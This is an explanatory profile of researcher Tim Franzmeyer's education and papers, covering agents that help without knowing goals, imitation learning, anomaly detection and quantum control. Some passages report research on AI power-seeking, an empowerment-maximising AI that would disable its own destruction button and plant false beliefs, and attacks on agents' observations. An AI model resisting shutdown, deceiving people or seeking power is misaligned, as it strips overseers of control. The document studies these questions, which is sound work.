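# Tim Franzmeyer: education, Oxford doctorate and research

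## What public records show of Franzmeyer's education, doctorate and posts

Tim Franzmeyer is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from the University of Oxford. Franzmeyer's early papers are about artificial agents, which are programs that learn to act from rewards, from recorded behaviour and alongside other agents. The later papers are about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and how far people can rely on their answers.

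Two papers list Franzmeyer's affiliations from just before Oxford. Franzmeyer's home page covers the doctorate up to May 2025, and an Oxford research group's web page shows that Franzmeyer has since graduated.

### ETH Zurich and the brain-mapping paper

Franzmeyer's first journal paper, *Scalable Biologically-Aware Skeleton Generation for Connectomic Volumes* (Matejek, Franzmeyer and colleagues, 2022), presented a faster way to trace the shape of nerve cells through very large images of brain tissue. *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* received the manuscript on 6 November 2020. The paper's author note lists Franzmeyer in the Department of Mechanical and Process Engineering at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university.

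Most of the other authors worked at Harvard. Brian Matejek, who shares first authorship with Franzmeyer, and the computer scientist Hanspeter Pfister were at its engineering school, and the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman was at its Center for Brain Science. The paper lists no Harvard post for Franzmeyer, so it doesn't show that he worked in Pfister's group.

The paper is in connectomics, which aims to map the brain's wiring from electron-microscope images. Software divides an image volume into voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and labels each with the neuron it belongs to. The volumes run to hundreds of terabytes, so researchers reduce each neuron to a skeleton, a thin line down the middle of every branch, which takes far less work to measure and check.

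An accurate skeleton also improves the wiring diagram. Most diagrams count the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and treat the count as the strength of the connection. But a signal's strength at the cell body also depends on how far it travels and how thick the branch is, so one pair of neurons may share three or four times as many synapses as another pair and still have a weaker connection.

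Matejek and colleagues build the skeleton in three stages:

- They fill "bubbles", pockets inside a neuron that the labelling software has wrongly marked as empty. Neurons are solid, so any fully enclosed gap must be an error.
- A neural network finds the cell bodies. These take up about 64% of the labelled volume on average but have no branches worth tracing, so the program can skip their interiors.
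- The program peels voxels off the surface, layer by layer, and removes a voxel only if the neuron keeps its topology, meaning that nothing breaks apart and no new hole opens. It never removes a synapse or a point on the surface of the cell body, so the line that remains joins every synapse to the cell body. A shortest-path search then clears away loops and measures the distance from each synapse to the cell body.

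The program cuts the volume into blocks so that many processors can work at once. It keeps the skeleton whole across a cut by fixing anchor points on the walls between blocks and protecting those points from removal too.

In the best case, on images of a zebra finch's brain with 407 neurons, the first two stages cut computing time more than tenfold, from 479.19 processor hours for the same program without them to 45.29. The finch data had been labelled fully automatically, which left some 24 million bubbles. A fruit-fly dataset that people had proofread had fewer than ten thousand bubbles and no cell bodies, and the filling step made the whole process about 9% slower on it. Compared with TEASER, the algorithm most used for the job, the full method ran about one and a half times as fast on the finch data and slightly slower on the fly data.

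Matejek, Pfister and four others had already published the peeling stage in 2019. The later paper added two authors, Franzmeyer and Lichtman, and its new parts are the bubble filling, the search for cell bodies and the division into blocks. There is no record of who did which part.

### The move to Oxford

Two versions of one paper show Franzmeyer's move from ETH Zurich to Oxford. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) asked whether one agent can help another without knowing what the other wants. The first version, from July 2021, lists an ETH Zurich affiliation and email address for Franzmeyer, and a later version lists Oxford ones. The paper appeared in 2022 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

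The home page lists Franzmeyer as a "fourth-year PhD student", and its latest news item is from May 2025. (Oxford calls the degree a DPhil.) If May 2025 fell in that fourth year, Franzmeyer would have started in autumn 2021. This date is an inference, though it fits the change of affiliation.

Most of the Oxford papers are based on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to outcomes, such as a point for reaching a goal. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, often partly random, for choosing an action in each situation.

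Imitation learning does not use a reward. The designer records a person or another program doing the task and trains the agent to copy the recorded behaviour. Franzmeyer and colleagues start their paper from the practical weaknesses of learning from rewards and learning by imitation. Designers can easily misstate a reward and get behaviour they did not want, while supervision, including expert demonstrations, is hard to obtain in large amounts.

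### Torr, Henriques, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt

Franzmeyer's home page lists Philip Torr, João Henriques and Jakob Foerster as close collaborators at Oxford. It does not list any of them as a supervisor.

Torr is a professor and a fellow of both the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and leads the Torr Vision Group. The name refers to computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. The group's interests must be wider, because the four selected papers that Franzmeyer wrote with Torr deal with imitation, group behaviour, attacks on agents and tests of language models rather than recognising images. The group's page lists 21 graduate students and 56 who have graduated.

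Henriques, also at Oxford, is the most consistent co-author of the three. Papers written with Franzmeyer run from the 2021 altruism paper to a 2025 paper on language models.

Foerster is an associate professor in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science and, by Foerster's own account, splits the working week evenly between the university and FAIR, a Meta research laboratory. According to Foerster's Oxford profile, Foerster did a doctorate at Oxford, with spells at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and helped to bring deep multi-agent reinforcement learning to the forefront of AI research. In that field, several agents learn in the same environment, so the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Foerster later developed the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work with partners it has never trained with.

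Foerster's laboratory at Oxford is called FLAIR. The university's profile expands the name as the Foerster Lab for AI Research, while the Deep RL Course's *Jakob Foerster* page, written for a lecture series, expands it as Foundations of Learning, AI, and Robotics. Foerster lists its interests as multi-agent reinforcement learning at scale and in the real world, coordination between people and AI, and AI's bearing on science and society. The list also includes "anything but supervised learning" (training a system on examples that already carry the right answer), provided that the work has a good motive and some chance of making a difference. Torr's group counts Franzmeyer among its graduates, and Franzmeyer's work with Foerster does not by itself amount to membership of FLAIR.

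Christian Schroeder de Witt is a fourth recurring co-author, on the papers about attacks on agents and about anomaly detection, which means recognising that a system's inputs no longer look like those it was trained on. Schroeder de Witt completed a doctorate in the Torr Vision Group, which now also lists Schroeder de Witt as a collaborating principal investigator, the usual title for a researcher who runs their own projects.

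The home page lists ten selected publications, and how often each co-author appears on them is a rough measure of who worked with Franzmeyer most.

| Co-author | Papers shared, of ten | Years of publication |
|---|---|---|
| João Henriques | 7 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Philip Torr | 4 | 2022 and 2024 |
| Jakob Foerster | 4 | 2024 |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | 2 | 2024 |

The counts overlap because Torr, Henriques and Foerster all co-wrote the same three 2024 papers. Two of the ten papers have none of the four as authors. One is the brain-mapping paper. The other, from 2025, applies reinforcement learning to the control of quantum systems. Franzmeyer wrote it with Jan Ole Ernst, Aniket Chatterjee and Axel Kuhn.

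Franzmeyer is first or joint first author on eight of the ten papers. Of the other two, Felipe Nuti led the one on language models and Linas Nasvytis led the one on anomaly detection.

Franzmeyer chose those ten for his home page, so the list is not a full record. A computer-science bibliography has 13 entries under *Tim Franzmeyer* for 2022 to 2025, but it counts one paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, and omits the quantum-control paper. A 2022 preprint on "illusionary attacks" also looks like an early version of a paper that ICLR published in 2024. With these adjustments, the two lists together contain twelve separate works. The two missing from the home page's selection are a paper on robot planning and one that grew out of an internship at Meta.

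### Internships at Meta and Google DeepMind

Franzmeyer did two industry internships during the doctorate, both in teams that work on post-training. A company first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and then post-trains it to make it useful and safe. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers or harmful requests paired with refusals.

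The first internship began on 15 June 2024 at Meta AI in Seattle. Franzmeyer joined the team responsible for safety in the post-training of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and worked with Yuning Mao, Luke Zettlemoyer and Madian Khabsa. Franzmeyer does not name Foerster among the colleagues there, despite Foerster's post at Meta. The internship led to a 2025 paper on fine-tuning a model to make fewer false statements.

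On 4 November 2024, less than five months after starting at Meta, Franzmeyer began an internship at Google DeepMind in Zurich. Franzmeyer worked on reasoning in the post-training team for Google's Gemini models, with Vikas Yadav, Eric Malmi and Aliaksei Severyn. Franzmeyer gives no end date for either internship and credits no paper to the one at DeepMind.

Franzmeyer's publications shifted from agents to language models around the time of the internships at Meta and Google. Apart from the brain-mapping work, the selected papers from before 2024 are about agents. The first on language models was accepted in 2024, before either internship began, so neither internship led Franzmeyer to the subject. Two of the three 2025 papers on the two lists are about fine-tuning.

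### After the doctorate

The Torr Vision Group lists "Dr. Tim Franzmeyer" last among its graduated PhD students, but Franzmeyer's home page still describes a fourth-year student. If that description was correct when Franzmeyer posted the last news item there, the doctorate ended after early May 2025. These records do not include the thesis title or date, its examiners, Franzmeyer's earlier degrees or a current employer.

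## Theory and small simulations: helping an agent whose goal is unknown

Franzmeyer's research on artificial agents starts with the 2021 altruism paper, in which an altruistic agent tries to help a leader without knowing the leader's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping as many options as possible open to the leader.

A more common approach is to infer the goal first. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain how someone behaves, but several rewards often explain the same behaviour. People's goals may also be vague or contradict each other.

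### Why more options should help

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, because these help with almost anything. In AI safety this is usually a worry, since an AI that gathers resources, whatever its goal, might take them from people. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use the hypothesis to argue that if options are useful for almost any goal, a helper can provide them without knowing the leader's goal.

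The theoretical support is a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, the left leading to one room and the right to two. The agent will stay for good in whichever room it picks, and each room carries a different reward. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right, so the right door is the better choice for most goals.

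The theorem covers much larger environments. Suppose one action leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, and the agent can't reach either set by another route. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the states favour the first action. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this proportion to three-quarters for one small example, in which the agent chooses whether to avoid a state it can never leave.

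The theorem describes a tendency across many reward functions, so it may not hold for a particular leader. If the leader's best room is on the left, a helper that steers it to the right does harm. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts perfectly, and it treats all the shuffled rewards alike, including ones that no real agent would have. It covers only an agent choosing for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues extended the idea to a second agent that opens doors for the first, and only experiments can test that extension.

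Thorstad's recent philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money, for example, would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it. Thorstad objects to the second claim, especially the version in which AI systems pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The criticism is less damaging here than it may seem, because the helper relies only on the first claim.

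### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues use "choice" to mean the number of different states an agent can reach, and they propose three ways to estimate it. In the formulas, S is the leader's state after n steps.

- **Discrete choice** counts the states that the leader has any chance of being in after n steps: DC = |range(S)|.
- **Entropic choice** also takes account of how likely each state is: EC = H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when the outcome is certain.
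- **Immediate choice** looks only one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state. It is then the entropy of the leader's policy: IC = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a.

Entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the count, so entropic choice is a cautious substitute for discrete choice. A program can estimate it by sampling when there are too many states to count.

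If the leader stands at a crossroads and is equally likely to take any of four moves, the entropy is 2 bits. If it knows its way and takes one of the four with probability 99.7% and each of the others with probability 0.1%, the entropy falls to about 0.03 bits, although all four paths are still open and discrete choice would still be four.

So immediate choice partly measures indecision, and a helper that maximises it could do so by making the leader less sure where to go. Franzmeyer and colleagues partly answer this by assuming that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it picks better actions more often but not always. Such a leader varies its moves when several actions are about equally good, but it varies them just as much when several are equally bad. The entropy of its moves therefore reflects how close the options are in value, not how good they are. Whether this entropy rises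 when the leader does well depends on the environment.

When two agents share a world, the state includes both their positions, so a helper could raise the entropy by moving at random. If the leader were locked in a cupboard while the helper moved among four cells, the plain formula could give 2 bits to a leader with no options. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the helper's actions. In effect, they take the joint entropy of the states and the helper's actions and subtract the entropy of the actions. This leaves only the variety that the helper did not cause, which is zero in the cupboard example.

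Choice is closely related to empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future states. Empowerment is the maximum of H(S) − H(S|A) over all ways of choosing the agent's action sequence A, where S is the future state. H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once the actions are known, so it is zero in a deterministic world. If the leader's actual policy is also used instead of the maximizing one, empowerment equals entropic choice.

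A helper can estimate choice by watching what happens, but to calculate another agent's empowerment, it has to know which actions that agent could take and have a simulator in which to try them.

### The experiments

In the main experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first and then froze its policy, so that only the helper went on learning.

In the small grid worlds, the leader has to reach an apple. In one layout, a door blocks the way unless the helper is standing on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a hallway, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. The researchers varied the horizon (the number of steps over which they measure choice) and the discount factor (the weight the helper gives to the leader's later choice).

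With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper held the door open and stayed clear of the hallway. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did not open the door. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the hallway. A hallway offers few moves, so an estimate of choice over a short horizon is low there, and the helper kept the leader out of the place the leader was trying to reach. Each setting gave the same result in all ten runs.

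An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, was less consistent and worked in both layouts only with a horizon of two steps. It opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps, and left the hallway clear only with horizons of one or two.

In the foraging simulation, two agents can eat an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first checked whether the leader's immediate choice rises when the leader does well. With a partner that moved at random, the leader's immediate choice averaged 19.1% of its maximum and its normalised reward was 4.0%. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55.3% and 94.3%. They then trained a helper to maximise the leader's immediate choice, which did about as well as a supervised helper that received the leader's own reward.

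In the tag game, three adversaries chase the leader, and three helpers try to protect it. With no helpers, the adversaries caught the leader 7.55 times per episode on average. Helpers that maximised the leader's immediate choice reduced this to 2.87. Supervised helpers reduced it to 6.94, or to 6.80 when they received the same small penalty for leaving the arena as the other helpers.

The supervised helpers in the tag game barely improved on having no helpers at all, so they had hardly learned the task. The result therefore doesn't show that a helper does better without knowing the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the supervised helpers learned so little because their reward was sparse. Apart from boundary penalties, it changed only when an adversary caught the leader, while the helpers trained with immediate choice got feedback at every step. The researchers had also adjusted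 the game, for example by slowing two of the three adversaries, so that differences would show up within a day of training.

In a smaller test in the appendix, which involves no movement, a helper hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. The score is how often a consumer fails to get what it prefers. Random allocation failed 33.6% of the time, the supervised helper 8.1%, and the versions based on choice between 7.1% and 8.2%.

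In foraging and tag, the researchers calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, rather than having the helper estimate the leader's choice from observation, so that estimation errors would not affect the result. This never told the helper the leader's goal, but it did provide information that nobody has about a person. The helper built its estimates from observed moves only in the grid worlds, so there is much less evidence that a helper can learn from observation alone than that choice is a useful reward.

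### Motive, caveats and the problem of mistakes

Franzmeyer and the two co-authors said the work was motivated by value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They were concerned about agents entering the real world oblivious to what others want, and proposed supplementing ordinary rewards with choice to bias an agent towards altruism. They acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee that the agent will serve the other agent's reward, and cited the blocked hallway as a failure that depends on the settings.

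Having more options can also let people make worse mistakes. Most parents put a fence at the top of a staircase, even though it takes an option away from a small child. A helper that used entropic choice with a long horizon would put up the fence too, provided it could predict the fall, because a bad fall takes away far more options than the fence does. This reasoning doesn't work for immediate choice, which looks only one step ahead and is the measure Franzmeyer and colleagues used in their larger experiments. It also doesn't cover options that let one person hurt another.

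### Later work on assistance by empowerment

Researchers have since extended the idea beyond small grids, mostly under the name of empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions affect the future under the policy the person actually follows. Like Franzmeyer's version of choice, it avoids searching over every possible policy. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience, so the method can work with images.

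They also proved that, for a person who plans far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The average is over all the goals the person might have, and the proof assumes that those goals cover the possible states evenly. Like Turner's theorem, the result guarantees nothing for one person with one goal.

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the assistant built by Myers and colleagues scored 91.33 in a cramped kitchen, against 69.26 for one that moved at random and 5.13 for Assistance via Empowerment. The "human" in these tests was a program that imitates human players. Myers and colleagues also give an example of a goal that reduces a person's options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, but no assistant should discourage them for that reason.

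The first test with language models and real people came a year later. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write only predictable code. They cut off existing programs at some point and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a set threshold, so it fills in routine code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

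The negative logarithm of that probability is a rough estimate of the entropy of what the programmer writes next, and the researchers set a fixed limit for it. This entropy is nearly the same quantity as immediate choice, although Ellis and colleagues do not cite the altruism paper. Their version works better for people who know what they want. It measures the language model's uncertainty, so a programmer who has already decided what to type still counts as having a choice if the model can't predict it.

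Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Of these, 78% said they preferred the trained one. The programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the other. But its suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent, so some of the preference may be for an assistant that interrupts less. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because in simulations with another language model as the programmer, the method also led to a larger share of problems being solved than assistants limited to ten tokens did. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ a good deal from everyday programming.

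*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same measure to the AI system itself, using a language-model agent's empowerment as an indicator of its capability. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could create a power-seeking agent by training an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's.

Most of these helpers serve only one person or agent, with no bystander whom the help could harm. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). On five-by-five grids, an assistant moves boxes to help a user while the bystander pursues its own goals. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if it has less influence over its future than it would have beside an assistant that acts at random. They tested two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and inferring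 the user's goal, on 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: maximising empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In every row, maximising empowerment did less damage than inferring the goal, though the difference is statistically significant only in the last two. It still harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts. In one layout, the assistant ended up occupying the bystander's goal, much as Franzmeyer's helper had blocked the hallway.

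Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and it is not obvious how much weight each person should get.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that deals with several of these problems. For every goal a person might have, it estimates how likely they would be to reach it if they tried. It then combines these probabilities into a single figure in bits, so that someone who is sure to reach any one of four goals they try for has 2 bits of power. Being decisive doesn't lower a person's score, because the measure considers what they would do under each goal separately. The drawback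 is that the AI needs a model of how people would behave with goals they may not have.

That model can include human error. An AI that followed the measure would limit the number of options it offers, since people choose badly from very long lists, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. Across a population, the measure gives the most weight to people with the least power.

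Heitzig and Potham also find less welcome consequences. The AI would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. These results come from small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham leave the experiments to a later paper.

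## Experiments on recorded behaviour and simulated control

The helper in the 2021 altruism paper learned by trial and error in a simulated world. In three papers from 2022 to 2024, Franzmeyer and co-authors started instead from recordings of others' behaviour. Such recordings contain bad behaviour as well as good, and the demonstrator may have a different body from the learner.

### Choosing whom to imitate

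Imitation is harder when a recording shows a group and only the group has a score. A football result doesn't show how much each player contributed, and a traffic record may count accidents without showing which drivers tend to cause them. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to copy only the members who improve the group's score.

Economists usually divide credit with the Shapley value. It measures how much a group's score rises when a member joins, averaged over every order in which the group could form. This requires scores for groups of different sizes, and nobody has ever recorded a football team of twelve. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed the Exchange Value, which compares only groups of the same size. It is the expected change in a group's score when an agent takes the place of a randomly chosen one. If all groups have the same size, this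 comes to:

EV(i) = average score of the groups with agent i − average score of the groups without agent i

Suppose three cooks work in pairs. Ana and Ben score 10, Ana and Cleo score 8, and Ben and Cleo score 3. Their Exchange Values are:

- Ana: (10 + 8)/2 − 3 = 6
- Ben: (10 + 3)/2 − 8 = −1.5
- Cleo: (8 + 3)/2 − 10 = −4.5

Exchange Values always add up to zero, so they measure each agent relative to the others in the same record. In a record of only reckless drivers, the least reckless would still have a positive value. When scores exist for groups of every size, the Exchange Value ranks agents in the same order as the Shapley value, because EV = n/(n − 1) × (SV − v(N)/n). SV is the agent's Shapley value, n is the number of agents and v(N) is the score of all the agents together.

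The next step is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. Franzmeyer and colleagues clone only the agents whose Exchange Value is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold gives better examples but fewer of them. With a threshold of zero, the network would learn from Ana alone, including Ana's work in the weaker pair. A cruder method would keep the best-scoring pairs and copy everyone in them, which would include Ben, and also Cleo if it kept two pairs.

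Real records rarely include every possible group, and some give each person a new identity in every game. Two players who each appear only once, in the same game, must then get equal credit. To address this, the researchers clustered similar agents and estimated one Exchange Value per cluster. For the cooking game Overcooked, they first clustered players by how often they chose each action in the 200 most common situations. They then adjusted the clusters to spread the Exchange Values as widely as possible, because the values differ most when each cluster contains players who contribute similarly. Random clusters have similar averages because they mix strong and weak players.

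The mathematical justification assumes that a group's score is the sum of its members' contributions, which is not true if, for example, one cook blocks another. In simulated Overcooked data with half of the possible groups recorded, the clustering still reduced the variation in the cooks' underlying cooperativeness within clusters by about 89%. Nobody can run the same check on the human data, because the players' true contributions are unknown.

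The experiments used three environments:

- **Tragedy of the Commons.** Agents draw on a shared pool that starts at 200 units and grows by 25% at each step. They follow fixed rules, such as taking ten units every time or copying the others' average. The researchers scored groups in three ways, one of which was the size of the pool at the end.
- **Overcooked.** Two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The researchers simulated 100 cooks, some of them adversarial cooks who could block the counter, and also used anonymised recordings of people.
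- **StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.** Teams of three to six agents fight battles in a video game. The recorded agents came from different stages of training, so their skill varied widely.

The method imitated the top tenth of agents in the commons, the top third in StarCraft and the top half in Overcooked. The researchers then filled every place in the group with copies of the learned policy and measured the group's score. The table gives averages over five runs.

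| Recorded data | Copy everyone | Copy the best groups | Copy by Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 12 agents, final pool | 2,693.6 | 5,324.2 | 10,576.8 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, a quarter adversarial | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, people | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, a quarter adversarial | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, people | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |
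| StarCraft, scenario 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, scenario 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, scenario 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The gains are largest where some of the recorded agents do serious damage, as in the commons and the Cramped Room with adversarial cooks. They are much smaller with human players, where the lead over copying the best groups in the Cramped Room is only about one standard deviation, which is weak evidence from five runs. Copying the best groups scored highest in the Coordination Ring with adversarial cooks, although every method did badly there and the recorded pairs had averaged a score of only 3.

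The StarCraft figures reflect two kinds of selection, a detail given only in the paper's appendix. The researchers found that the method did much better if they first removed the low-scoring battles and then selected individuals from the rest.

A fourth method, OMAR, is meant to learn a high-reward policy from recordings alone. It did worse than copying everyone, but it is designed for a reward at every step, and here it had only one score at the end of each recording.

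The approach assumes that an agent behaves similarly across recordings, and it requires someone to decide what the group's score should measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues also warn that a larger system could misuse Exchange Values to judge the people in a dataset.

### Different bodies and unknown rewards

*Learn what matters* (Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques, 2022) presents a method for imitating demonstrators whose bodies, or in principle whose surroundings, differ from the learner's. The method first selects the measurements of the demonstrator that best distinguish real successive moments in the recording from pairs of moments drawn at random. For simulated running robots, these were mainly the position of the torso. A network called the discriminator then learns to distinguish the learner's movements from the demonstrator's, and the learner is rewarded when the discriminator confuses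 the two. At the same time, another network learns to translate the learner's measurements into the demonstrator's. A one-legged "hopper" and a two-legged "walker" trained this way covered about half the distance they managed when trained on their true rewards, and a "half-cheetah" about 13%. The main limit is that the problem has no single right answer. A humanoid robot learning from a cheetah could crawl as the cheetah does, or walk in the same direction. With only three measurements to match, the hopper and the half-cheetah both lay down and pushed themselves along the floor.

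In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) inferred a reward from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does. A diffusion model generates an image, or in this case a path through a maze, by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The researchers trained one model on journeys between random points and another on journeys to a fixed goal. Given the same noisy path, the two models correct it in different directions. A third network then learned a reward ρ whose slope matches that difference, ∇ρ = s₂ − s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the outputs of the first and second models. Across 32 combinations of maze and goal, the learned reward peaked at the true goal in 78% of cases. The method can recover only what distinguishes the two models, so it requires an existing model of the desired behaviour.

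### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Agents trained in any of these ways can fail when conditions change. A system that detects the change in time can switch to a safe action, such as parking a driverless car at the roadside. Researchers usually test anomaly detectors by disturbing a familiar simulation. For example, in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered physical parameters or corrupted the images the agent received.

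In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues argued that such tests leave out a common kind of fault. The usual artificial noise is independent from one moment to the next, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes related errors across a series of images. The leading detector, PEDM, predicts the next state of the world from the current one and treats a large error as a warning, so it can miss a fault that adds only a little error at each step. Franzmeyer and Schroeder de Witt jointly supervised the work.

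For the new tests, the researchers trained agents in simulations that were noisy from the start. At a random moment they changed the pattern of the noise but not its strength, so that each value depended on an earlier one:

Y(t) = φ Y(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is a fresh random value and φ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. In a variant, the noise depends on its value two steps back. Some tests added the noise only to the agent's observations, and others added it to the state of the simulated world.

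The proposed detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics for each measurement over the last ten steps, such as the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. An isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees that split the data at random, then scores how unusual these statistics are. An unusual point tends to end up on its own after only a few splits. DEXTER averages the scores over all the measurements.

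An extended version, DEXTER+C, decides when to raise the alarm. It keeps a running total, S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + A(t) − Ā), where A(t) is the current score and Ā is the average score under normal conditions. Slightly raised scores therefore build up over time. The researchers set the alarm level so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger it.

They measured accuracy by the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 1. DEXTER had the best result in 30 of the 32 new settings, and in many of them PEDM did little better than guessing. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise the alarm after the observations became abnormal, while PEDM with the same alarm rule took 79 to 199.

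DEXTER sometimes performed poorly even where it was the best method. When the noise affected the state of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and depended on the previous step, DEXTER scored between 0.51 and 0.56 and usually raised the alarm at the very end of the episode or not at all.

On the older tests, DEXTER was generally better at detecting minor disturbances and PEDM at detecting severe ones. In one severe Cartpole test, PEDM detected the disturbance after about one step, while DEXTER+C missed it for the whole episode. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using the two together, which seems sensible because they have different weaknesses. All the tests were simulated, and none included faults that affect several sensors in a related way. Later papers on detectors that cite the work include *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran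 and colleagues, 2025) and *DEEDEE* (2025).

In *Illusory Attacks* (2024), Franzmeyer and six co-authors showed that an attacker can tamper with an agent's observations in ways that are hard to notice, and called for better detectors and hardware-level defences.

### Designing pulses for quantum devices

Quantum computers store information in qubits, and operators change a qubit's state with carefully shaped laser or microwave pulses. Ernst, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control under Physical Constraints*, trained an agent to design those pulses. In most of the experiments, the agent proposes a whole pulse at once, a simulator computes its effect, and the reward depends mainly on fidelity, which measures how close the final state is to the intended one. A fidelity of 1 is a perfect match.

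The reward uses the logarithm of the error, −log(1 − F), where F is the fidelity. Raising the fidelity from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, so the agent is still rewarded for improving when it is already close to perfect.

An agent left to chase fidelity alone may find pulses that no laboratory could produce. Ernst and colleagues restricted the search in two ways:

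- **No overly fast changes.** The simulator takes smaller steps when the quantum state changes quickly, so the researchers capped the number of steps and gave any pulse that reached the cap the worst possible reward. Slow changes are less likely to push the system into unwanted states. The cap also saves computing time, because up to 1,024 agents train side by side and the slowest simulation holds up all the others.
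- **Smooth pulses.** Real electronics cannot jump instantly to full power. Each pulse therefore starts and ends at zero, passes through a smoothing filter and loses reward if it is still too jagged.

The cap has a cost, since it may rule out good solutions that depend on very fast changes.

The researchers simulated three systems. The first was a four-level version of the Λ (lambda) system, which occurs in atoms and quantum dots. The task was to move it from one low-energy state to another through a short-lived excited state. Fidelity averaged 0.999, against 0.989 for the same learning algorithm without the restrictions and 0.99 for the best older method in the comparison. For a Rydberg gate, a two-qubit operation on neutral atoms, the pulse reached a fidelity of 0.9996 in a quarter of a microsecond, compared with 0.997 in one microsecond for an earlier numerical solution. For resetting a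 transmon, a common type of superconducting qubit, fidelity was 0.9997.

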